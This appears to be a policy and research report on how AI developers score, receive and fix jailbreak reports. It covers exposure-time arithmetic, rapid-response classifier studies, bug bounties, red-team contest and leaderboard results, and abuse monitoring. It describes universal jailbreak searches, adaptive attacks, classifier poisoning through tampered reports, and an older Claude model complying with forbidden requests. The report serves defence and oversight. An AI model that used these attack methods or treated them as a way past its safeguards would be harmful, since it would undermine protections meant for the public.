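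Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would take in reports year-round, grade them against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each model's fixes took. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, whose title refers to the standard severity score for software flaws, similarly warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility. It suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is already developing a wider scoring system for AI flaws.

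Either would be more credible than self-grading, and so might the government process that CNAS proposes. But a government assessor can also have its own motives, as Anthropic's supporters would point out after June. A score from any of these bodies would be easier to trust if it came with the comparison tests, so that people who distrusted the assessor could repeat them.

### A baseline that moves

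Both industry scales compare a jailbreak with whatever else an attacker could use at the time. This helps a developer decide what to fix first, because blocking a request does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison can also hide a growing danger, because the same jailbreak gets a lower score as other models improve, even if attackers as a group are becoming more capable.

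The problem is worst when one technique works on several companies' models. Each company could point to the others' jailbroken models as existing tools and give itself a 0, and nobody would treat the jailbreak as urgent. The drafts should prevent this by having assessors give such a jailbreak a single score covering all the affected models.

Models with weak safeguards have a similar effect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's account of its tests, is subtitled *Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model*. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none for Fable 5. If a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do a task, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do the same task adds little and would score low. That score would be accurate for Fable 5, but a government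 that looked only at such scores could miss how easily attackers can get help with the task.

A different kind of score avoids the moving baseline. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The score is a weighted average of the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of test subjects the technique works on (30%) and the average fidelity of the answers (30%). In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is 6.95 for a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 test subjects and produces answers with an average fidelity of 80%.

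Here a jailbreak's score rises with each vendor it affects. But fidelity measures how much prohibited content the model produces, so an answer that anyone could find in a library might score as high as one that gives an attacker something new. A clearinghouse could use both kinds of score, one to decide whom to warn and the other what to fix first.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum's framework, like Anthropic's, covers only cyber jailbreaks. Neither would score Barton-Cooper's report that Grok had provided guidance on a chemical weapon. The subjects 0DIN covers include chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and genetic manipulation, according to Thal (2026) in *JEF Framework Expansion*.

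Developers can't apply the cyber axes to weapons unchanged. An assessor can run an exploit on a test computer to see whether it works, but can't safely build a chemical weapon to check a model's instructions, so specialists would have to estimate the capability gain. Breadth may also matter less, because a single correct answer about one weapon could be enough to cause mass casualties. If a jailbreak that produced only that answer scored 0 for breadth, adding up the axis scores might rank it below a much less dangerous one.

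Resilient Cyber also objects that the scores don't account for where a model is running. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is much less serious than jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers. This omission matters a great deal to businesses that build on a model, but less to a developer worried about criminals, because criminals can choose whichever version of the model suits them.

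### How much time a faster reply saves

For a simple model of response time, define a jailbreak's exposure as the number of days from when it first works until a fix reaches users:

exposure = days until discovery + waiting + triage + fixing

Discovery here means discovery by someone who reports the jailbreak. Waiting is the time between sending the report and a staff member reading it. Round-the-clock monitoring of submissions directly shortens only the waiting.

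In an invented example, a researcher finds a jailbreak 30 days after a model's release and reports it at 9 p.m. on a Friday. Nobody reads the report until 9 a.m. on Monday, 2.5 days later. Triage and fixing then take 5 days, so the exposure, counted from release to fix, is 37.5 days. If staff had read the report within an hour, the exposure would have been about 35 days, or 7% less.

If the researcher had instead reported the jailbreak on the day it first worked, the exposure would have been 7.5 days with the weekend delay and about 5 days without it. The same faster reply now reduces exposure by a third. The table compares it with other improvements, again using invented numbers:

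| Case | Discovery | Waiting | Triage and fixing | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late discovery, weekend delay | 30 days | 2.5 days | 5 days | 37.5 days |
| Same, but read within an hour | 30 days | 1 hour | 5 days | About 35 days |
| Same, but fixed faster | 30 days | 2.5 days | 1 day | 33.5 days |
| Same, but found sooner | 15 days | 2.5 days | 5 days | 22.5 days |
| Immediate report, weekend delay | 0 days | 2.5 days | 5 days | 7.5 days |
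| Immediate report, read within an hour | 0 days | 1 hour | 5 days | About 5 days |

When discovery is slow, paying people to look for jailbreaks could therefore help much more than reading reports overnight. But discovery is sometimes fast. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests. Reading reports faster helps most in the first days after a release, when skilled testers are likely to find jailbreaks quickly.

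The weekend delay is also close to the worst case for a team that works office hours. If staff read reports immediately from 9 to 5 on weekdays and reports arrive evenly throughout the week, the average wait is about 15 hours. Removing that wait would reduce exposure by about 2% if discovery takes 30 days, or 11% if the report is immediate. A real team with a backlog would have longer waits, but it could reduce them by hiring more people for the day shift.

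Severity scores can shorten the wait for the reports that matter most. A team that can check five reports a day might have 50 unread, one of them severe. If the team checks them in random order, the severe report waits about five days on average. If a quick first look puts it at the front, the team can check it on the first day. The other reports wait slightly longer, which is a good trade if the first look is reasonably accurate.

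By Anthropic's timeline of the Fable 5 case, discovery and waiting together took no more than about three days, while the fix may have taken more than two weeks. In practice, the shutdown ended the exposure on 12 June, because taking a model offline immediately stops every jailbreak of it, along with all legitimate uses.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

The benefit shrinks further if finders report only some jailbreaks. Suppose they report 20%, and the other 80% keep working for 180 days, until the developer happens to block them or retires the model. With the 37.5-day exposure for reported jailbreaks, the average exposure is:

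0.2 × 37.5 + 0.8 × 180 = 151.5 days

Reading every report within an hour cuts this to about 151 days, a reduction of 0.3%. Doubling the share of jailbreaks that people report, from 20% to 40%, cuts it to 123 days even with the slow replies, a reduction of 19%. On these numbers, a developer would gain far more from dropping a non-disclosure agreement that deters researchers than from staffing its inbox at night, provided that dropping the agreement brought in many more reports.

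A report that nobody reads should be counted with the unreported jailbreaks. In this example, reading it after 2.5 days instead of never would save 142.5 days of exposure. Then moving to a one-hour reply would save about 2.5 more days. A company that leaves reports unanswered, as SpaceXAI appears to have done with Barton-Cooper's, should first make sure that somebody reads them.

### What the arithmetic assumes

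The calculation counts every day equally, but misuse may be rare until a jailbreak becomes public. Suppose attackers use a technique once a day for 30 days, then someone reports it and posts it online at the same time, and use rises to 100 times a day. Attackers use it 780 times before the fix with the weekend delay and about 534 times with a one-hour reply, a reduction of nearly a third. Days of exposure fall by only 7% in the same case, so they can greatly understate the value of a quick reply to a jailbreak that is spreading.

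It can also overstate the value. If only the researcher knows about a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the weekend delay may cause no harm. And if staff read the report on Friday night but no engineer starts work on it until Monday, the faster reading doesn't help unless the night team can put a temporary block in place.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that dissatisfied researchers sometimes publish their findings to force a fix. A prompt reply from a person might persuade some of them to wait. That would make submission monitoring more valuable than the formula suggests, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

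Finally, the formula treats exposure as over once the fix reaches users. But if an attacker can get around the fix with a small change to the technique, exposure continues through the changed version of the jailbreak.

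## Experiments on fixing a reported jailbreak

A good report includes at least one working example of a jailbreak, which the developer can train its safety classifier to block. Blocking the altered versions that attackers will try next is harder. In laboratory tests, one example has been enough to stop most attempts that used the same technique, and most that used variations the researchers had prepared in advance. There is much less evidence about attackers who study a fix and work around it.

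### Training on one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues started this line of research with *Rapid Response* (2024). They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly.

A classifier trained on a single prompt may learn to recognize only that prompt. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model summarize how the example worked and write similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each technique. They compared five ways of using the results:

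- training the safety classifier on them;
- showing the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks whenever it reads a new prompt;
- training a simple statistical model on numerical representations of the prompts;
- having a language model write text patterns that match the jailbreaks, and blocking any prompt that fits one;
- adding text to each user's prompt to neutralize the attack.

They tested these defences with six jailbreak techniques on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each technique, they also prepared a variation they had not used to build the defences, to imitate an attacker who modifies a jailbreak after a developer blocks it.

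Training the classifier worked best. After one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of the unseen variations by 93.6%. These are relative reductions, so if 50 out of 100 attempts with a variation had succeeded before the fix, about 3 would succeed afterwards. Text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variations.

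When the researchers trained the classifier on only the original example, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated examples. Two developers could therefore get very different results from the same report.

The fix caused few extra false positives, but the test probably understates how many would occur in real use. The harmless requests came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations filtered for inappropriate content, so few of them would have resembled an attack, as many harmless cybersecurity requests do.

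Peng and colleagues also noted that rapid response works only if developers find out about jailbreaks before attackers do much with them, and they suggested bug bounties and responsible disclosure as ways to learn of them early. They considered rapid response a poor defence when a single answer could cause great harm, because the developer may act only after somebody has obtained that answer. Still, Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, listed rapid response among its safeguards in its May 2025 report.

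### Keeping a classifier up to date

A fix also becomes less effective as jailbreaks change. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

The researchers then retrained the classifier every week, using its own outputs on the latest prompts as labels. At a setting that blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained classifier missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the one trained only once missed about 4%. Training on human labels gave no better results than training on the classifier's own.

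This suggests that a developer can keep up with gradual changes without outside reports. But if a jailbreak looks nothing like earlier ones, the classifier may label it harmless, and retraining would then reinforce the mistake. Outside reports are most useful in this case. Piet and colleagues also tried to find new jailbreaks automatically by taking prompts that had produced harmful answers and checking whether the same technique worked for other harmful requests. This caught some jailbreaks that the retrained classifier had missed, but it was less accurate overall.

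*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then trains on them. The system needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Meta's LlamaGuard. But when other researchers later tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it flagged nothing and so never adapted.

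*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a product in use. Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, sells a safety classifier that screens requests to its customers' AI systems. When a new kind of harmful request gets through, Sangfor's staff confirm the problem and assemble at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and trains and tests a new version. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand.

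Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to fix 15 such problems, and the automated process fixed 14. Staff took over the other one after two failures because it involved a language in which the software wrote poor training data. The process can also enforce political rules, since one of the problems it fixed was "misinformation" about territorial sovereignty.

The fixes kept working after later updates. Ming and colleagues score the classifier out of 100, and the score falls when it misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. For the first jailbreak technique, the score rose from 73 to 97 after the fix and was still 96 five versions later. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks that the team reproduced from other researchers' work, so it generalized beyond the examples from Sangfor's customers.

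Sangfor's results are a little less impressive when applied to jailbreak reports. The company starts with at least 30 examples, while an outside researcher may send only one. The process handles only single requests and single exchanges, but serious cyberattacks usually take many of them. The 16 hours don't include the final review before release, so they cover only part of the time a jailbreak remains unfixed.

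### Anthropic's June 2026 classifier

Anthropic tested such a fix in the field with a new classifier for Fable 5. The company announced on 30 June that the classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said Fable 5 might still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them, so the figure is most comparable to the 99.6% reduction that Peng and colleagues measured for familiar attacks. Anthropic gave no separate figure for modified versions of the technique, which would have been a better guide to how long the fix might last.

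Anthropic gave no rate for the extra false positives in routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days of the model's return about tighter restrictions on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. The biology complaints probably had another cause, because the new classifier targeted a cybersecurity technique.

Even a low rate of false positives can be a serious problem for a widely used model. An earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 of every million requests. The company's researchers wrote that this rate, together with the extra computation, had made the system less practical to deploy.

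Anthropic later reduced false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said some customers were by then looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

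A developer that relaxes a classifier can also accidentally undo an earlier fix. Anthropic says its classifiers might change over time in response to feedback, so the 99% figure describes one version in June and needs retesting after each change.

Sangfor's results show that a fix doesn't always increase false positives. After training on requests for help with gambling, its classifier caught 99% of the harmful ones, up from 43%, and wrongly blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones, down from 18%. The training data included harmless questions about gambling, such as requests for material that discourages it. Separating harmful requests from harmless ones is harder in cybersecurity, because a classifier can't learn from examples to tell a hired tester from a criminal who sends the same request. Anthropic may also need to know who the user is.

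### Why a block rate is not a rate of harm

The 99% figure covers only attempts to use one technique on one model. The fix's effect on harmful outputs depends on how many of them came from that technique.

Suppose attackers get 1,000 harmful answers a month from a model, 50 of them with the reported technique. A new classifier that blocks 99% of attempts with that technique would cut the total by about 5%, to about 950. If the technique had produced 900 of the answers, the same block rate would cut the total by about 89%. Either reduction would be smaller if attackers switched to another technique. Anthropic has not published the figures needed for this calculation for Fable 5.

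Attackers can also try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't guarantee that a determined attacker will fail. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and abuse monitoring might stop the attacker long before the hundredth.

Anthropic's handling of blocked requests makes the figure even harder to interpret. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5's work in Amazon's report, so the user might still get much the same answer.

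Anthropic mainly wants to prevent misuse of Fable 5's more advanced abilities, and sending borderline requests to a weaker model helps with that. But the weaker model may still answer a request that was blocked on Fable 5, so Fable 5's block rate can't be treated as the block rate for Anthropic's whole service.

### Older models that remain on sale

Developers often keep selling an older model after releasing a better-protected one. In August 2026 TechCrunch tested Claude Opus 4.6 after an independent British researcher found that it would write sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. According to 凤凰网's *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, the model complied with all ten of TechCrunch's direct requests. An independent AI safety researcher reviewed the method and found it reasonable.

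The ten direct requests needed no jailbreak, so they exposed a general weakness in the model's refusals. The researcher had also used a jailbreak that worked on Opus 4.6 and two other older models, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, but failed on the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Anthropic might have fixed this jailbreak deliberately, or the newer models might be better at refusing in general. Either way, customers using the older models didn't get the improvement.

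Many people were still using these models. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, recorded about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August and a daily peak of 5 million for Haiku 4.5, according to 凤凰网. According to *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026), Opus 4.6 was still available in November, and Anthropic listed 5 February 2027 as its earliest retirement date.

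According to Scott in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, the researcher had reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty but received only automated replies. If so, his experience was similar to Barton-Cooper's with SpaceXAI, although explicit fiction is far less dangerous than guidance on a chemical weapon. Anthropic might reasonably have given the report a low priority, but it could have told him that.

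How easily a developer can extend a jailbreak fix to older models depends on the type of fix. Training the next model differently leaves older models unchanged. A safety classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can update it much more often and could, in principle, put the same updated classifier in front of every model it sells. It would still have to test the classifier with each model, because a classifier tuned for one might block too much on another.

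Leaving a weakness unfixed in an older model is sometimes defensible, because a less capable model is usually less useful to an attacker. But this reasoning doesn't hold when the older model can do the same harmful task as the new one. If a government or developer wants a promise to fix serious jailbreaks to cover such models, it should specify that the promise applies to every model still on sale.

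### Attackers who adapt and reports that never come

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the attacks in advance. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or tailor their jailbreaks to it. Peng and colleagues' unseen variations come closer to real conditions, but nobody designed them by probing the updated classifier for what it still missed.

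Defences perform much worse when attackers can adjust. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tests two static defences against an automated attacker that adapts its approach. The attacker succeeded 50% of the time against an unprotected AI agent, and 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against the two defences. The defences therefore reduced the success rate by about 20% and 30% in relative terms, far less than the 93.6% reduction that Peng and colleagues found for unseen variations.

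The comparison isn't exact, because the two fixed defences could not learn from the attacks. A fairer test of rapid response would run for many rounds, with the developer updating its classifier after each successful attack and the attacker responding to each update. The most useful result would be how much more effort the attacker needed in each round, since a fix that makes the next jailbreak harder is valuable even if it doesn't prevent it.

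An open reporting channel also lets attackers interfere with fixes. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampered submissions can corrupt a classifier trained by rapid response, making it block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Developers therefore need to check reports before training on them, even if this slows the fix. Sangfor has a person confirm each new problem partly for this reason.

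All of these methods also need an example to learn from, either from a report or from the developer's own monitoring. If nobody reports a jailbreak and monitoring misses it, the developer has to rely on fixes for other jailbreaks to block it too.

Ming and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this helps. Before any updates, Sangfor's classifier scored 58 on the jailbreak technique that the company fixed last. Fixes for five other problems raised the score to 69, and training on examples of the technique itself then raised it to 97. The five earlier fixes provided about a quarter of the total improvement.

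## Paid contests and independent tests: what outsiders find

Skilled outsiders choose their own attacks in contests and independent tests. They have found that the best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak since early 2025, but experts with enough time and access still succeed.

### Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new safety classifiers. To pass each of the challenge's eight levels, participants had to get the model to answer a question about CBRN weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with several different jailbreaks.

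The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned $55,000 between them. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used separate jailbreaks for different questions. The advertised prizes totaled $30,000, so Anthropic evidently paid for more than the first success of each kind.

Few participants succeeded, which suggests that the classifiers would stop most casual attackers. But those attackers could get through if someone shared a universal jailbreak with them, and this one took at most a week to find.

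### The defence that Anthropic tested for 1,700 hours

In January 2026, Anthropic published bounty results for four versions of its classifiers. It gave testers eight CBRN questions and counted an answer as successful if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

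| Classifier system | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

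Anthropic estimates from its usage logs that testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They could earn up to $35,000. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

Anthropic claims only that no single jailbreak got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, though one got answers to six or seven. The same paper also describes universal jailbreaks as ones that work on a majority of the questions in a domain. By that looser definition, the testers probably found one.

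The final version's low rate also depends on a single high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If that version had been as weak as the oldest system, testers would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate, so the newer designs are fairly likely to be better than the old one. It is much less certain which of the newer ones is best. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards along the way, so the rounds are not strictly comparable.

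Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic adds in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one jailbreak that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions. In the next round, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts.

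The GPT-5.5 contest of April 2026 kept the $25,000 reward but had only five questions. Cyber Security News reported that the contest covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, so a jailbreak that worked only on the ChatGPT website would not have qualified.

Testing ended on 27 July, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the outcome. Participants can't reveal it either, because their non-disclosure agreement covers all findings.

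One indirect clue is that OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on 9 July. Under the original rules, only the first finder would receive the reward. OpenAI had little reason to raise a prize that somebody had already won, so it had probably not paid the full reward by then. But it may instead have decided to pay for further jailbreaks. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and any partial successes, none of which would help an attacker.

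### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers rather than for prizes. It developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request the company had supplied. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many steps.

OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI gave it. Other outside testers tried the final version, and it blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks confirmed in their own campaigns. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether the institute's jailbreak still worked.

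OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily. Four private testing organizations had access for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It fixed everything the four organizations found before the launch. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests. Some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

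An attacker gains less from a jailbreak that also makes the model less capable. When Anthropic tested two attacks of the kinds that had beaten its older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 seem not to have reduced the model's capability, so counting successes alone understates how worrying they are.

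In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also depended on the subject, with biological misuse taking about 5 hours and other harmful content 10 minutes. A model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering work on safeguards.

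These times are a poor guide to how long a criminal would need. The institute's testers have years of practice and had inside information about GPT-5.6's safeguards. But a criminal group can keep trying for months or wait for somebody else to publish a technique.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran the same attacks against models from four companies in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report collecting 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combining them into 1,500 candidates. Software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

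The researchers screened each candidate on a few harmful requests and tested the promising ones more thoroughly. The final test had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
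|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert's experience made a large difference. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

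The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. They also depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical report also gives $206, which includes an allowance for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

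The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure. When none of 1,000 random candidates works, up to about 0.3% of all candidates could still work, at the 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the search could have missed anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, many of them nearly identical.

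Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They tested the models only in ordinary chats, not as agents. These limits help explain why they found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had jailbroken in six hours, although OpenAI had also changed its safeguards in the meantime.

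FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the model had returned with the new classifier, so the result doesn't apply to the version that Amazon tested in June. A test for universal jailbreaks could also miss a narrow jailbreak, which is how Anthropic described Amazon's finding.

Automated graders decided whether each attack had worked. The researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. A biology jailbreak that worked on every request might therefore have scored only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks they counted may have been less useful to an attacker than they looked.

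FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publishing, so its tests also served as a private disclosure. It has promised to add new models as companies release them. The July report doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, and its results for older models are weak evidence of how these two would perform.

### What a contest with no winner proves

If nobody wins a contest, the people who entered didn't find a qualifying jailbreak in the time they spent. How far this result applies to other attackers depends on who entered, what they were allowed to attack and how the organizers judged success.

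Roughly one participant in 339 found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge. At that rate, a contest with 100 similar participants would end without a winner about 74% of the time, even though the model was vulnerable. Developers can improve the odds of finding a jailbreak by selecting skilled applicants, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. But non-disclosure agreements may deter some of the best people, and the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system were working outside its bounty.

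A contest's scope can also exclude a model's weakest points. OpenAI's contest for GPT-5.5 covered biology, while UK AISI's jailbreak was for hacking. The contest could have ended without a winner while a universal jailbreak for hacking still worked.

The scoring rules also affect the results. A technique that works on 80% of harmful requests, independently for each request, would comfortably count as universal in FAR.AI's test. But it would get answers to every question only 33% of the time in a five-question contest, 17% in an eight-question contest and 11% in a ten-question contest. Participants can try again, so their real chances would be better. An attacker, however, may need only one of the answers.

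A contest with no winner is most informative when the developer reports how hard people tried. Anthropic reported that one attack got partway in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, which gives outsiders a rough idea of the difficulty. They would learn much less from an announcement that nobody had claimed a prize. A winning entry proves that the model had a weakness, regardless of how many people entered.

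### Whether bounties made the difference

The two models that withstood FAR.AI's test came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay for some jailbreaks, while the two that failed came from Google and SpaceXAI, which exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. This pattern alone does not show that the bounties made the difference.

Four models are too few to show that bounties have an effect. There are six ways to pick two models out of four, so even if bounties had no effect, the two models without a known universal jailbreak would be the two with bounties one time in six by chance. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but these come from the same two companies and so add little independent evidence.

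Anthropic and OpenAI also differ from the other two in ways that could explain the result even if bounties had no effect. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both companies have worked with UK AISI, according to Davies, and OpenAI has paid for private testing and large automated searches. FAR.AI has tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may already have fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods tend to find. A company that takes jailbreaks seriously will probably do all of this and also offer a bounty.

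Strong safeguards may also make a bounty affordable. If SpaceXAI offered $25,000 for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, people with FAR.AI's tools could find one for about $58. A company in that position would do better to fix the known weaknesses before offering rewards.

The results by subject also fit poorly with the idea that bounties explain the gap. Both companies' paid contests have concentrated on biological and other CBRN weapons, yet Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted cyber jailbreaks just as well. Anthropic opened its unpaid cyber programme in July, but only about two weeks before the test. FAR.AI also found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models, including the two whose developers pay nothing for jailbreaks. The graders' high miss rate in biology makes that comparison less certain. But the researchers used the same method on the older Grok 4.3 and found ten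 biology jailbreaks, compared with none in Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI seems to have improved its biology safeguards without a jailbreak bounty.

A ranking of developers based on one test might look quite different on another. The security company F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in August. But *aiXamine* (2026), which tested older models, gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models more than 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, ahead of Claude 4.5 with 98 and GPT-5 with 90. Alibaba isn't known to have a bounty for jailbreaks. Its models are also open-weight (anyone can download them), and Davies found such models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Alibaba's high scores may therefore reflect the particular attacks in the test.

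Anthropic's own account of its classifiers is better evidence than a comparison of four companies that outside testing helps, because it links outsiders' findings to a particular change in the safeguards. Testers broke the older system in two main ways, and Anthropic designed a new classifier to address them. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities then fell by about half. This doesn't show that a bounty was necessary, since hired experts might have found the same weaknesses.

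A better test of bounties would follow the same companies over time. If Google started paying for cyber jailbreaks, for example, researchers could measure whether Gemini's resistance improved faster in cybersecurity than in areas the bounty didn't cover. Google would also need to publish which fixes came from bounty reports, because it might strengthen its cyber safeguards for other reasons.

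## Observation of deployed systems: what abuse monitoring catches

Abuse monitoring deals with real attackers rather than contest participants. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the findings, which are the closest thing to a direct record of misuse.

### From a flagged request to a ban

The first checks run while the model is still answering. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI can pause a GPT-5.6 answer while the slower of its two classifiers processes the conversation. If that classifier classifies the answer as disallowed, the user never sees it.

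Later checks cover more than a single conversation. A flag can trigger a review of the whole account, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who asks similar technical questions. Anthropic likewise lists "offline monitoring" among Fable 5's safeguards, alongside classifiers and access controls.

People then examine some of the flagged accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, and OpenAI refers some cases to the police.

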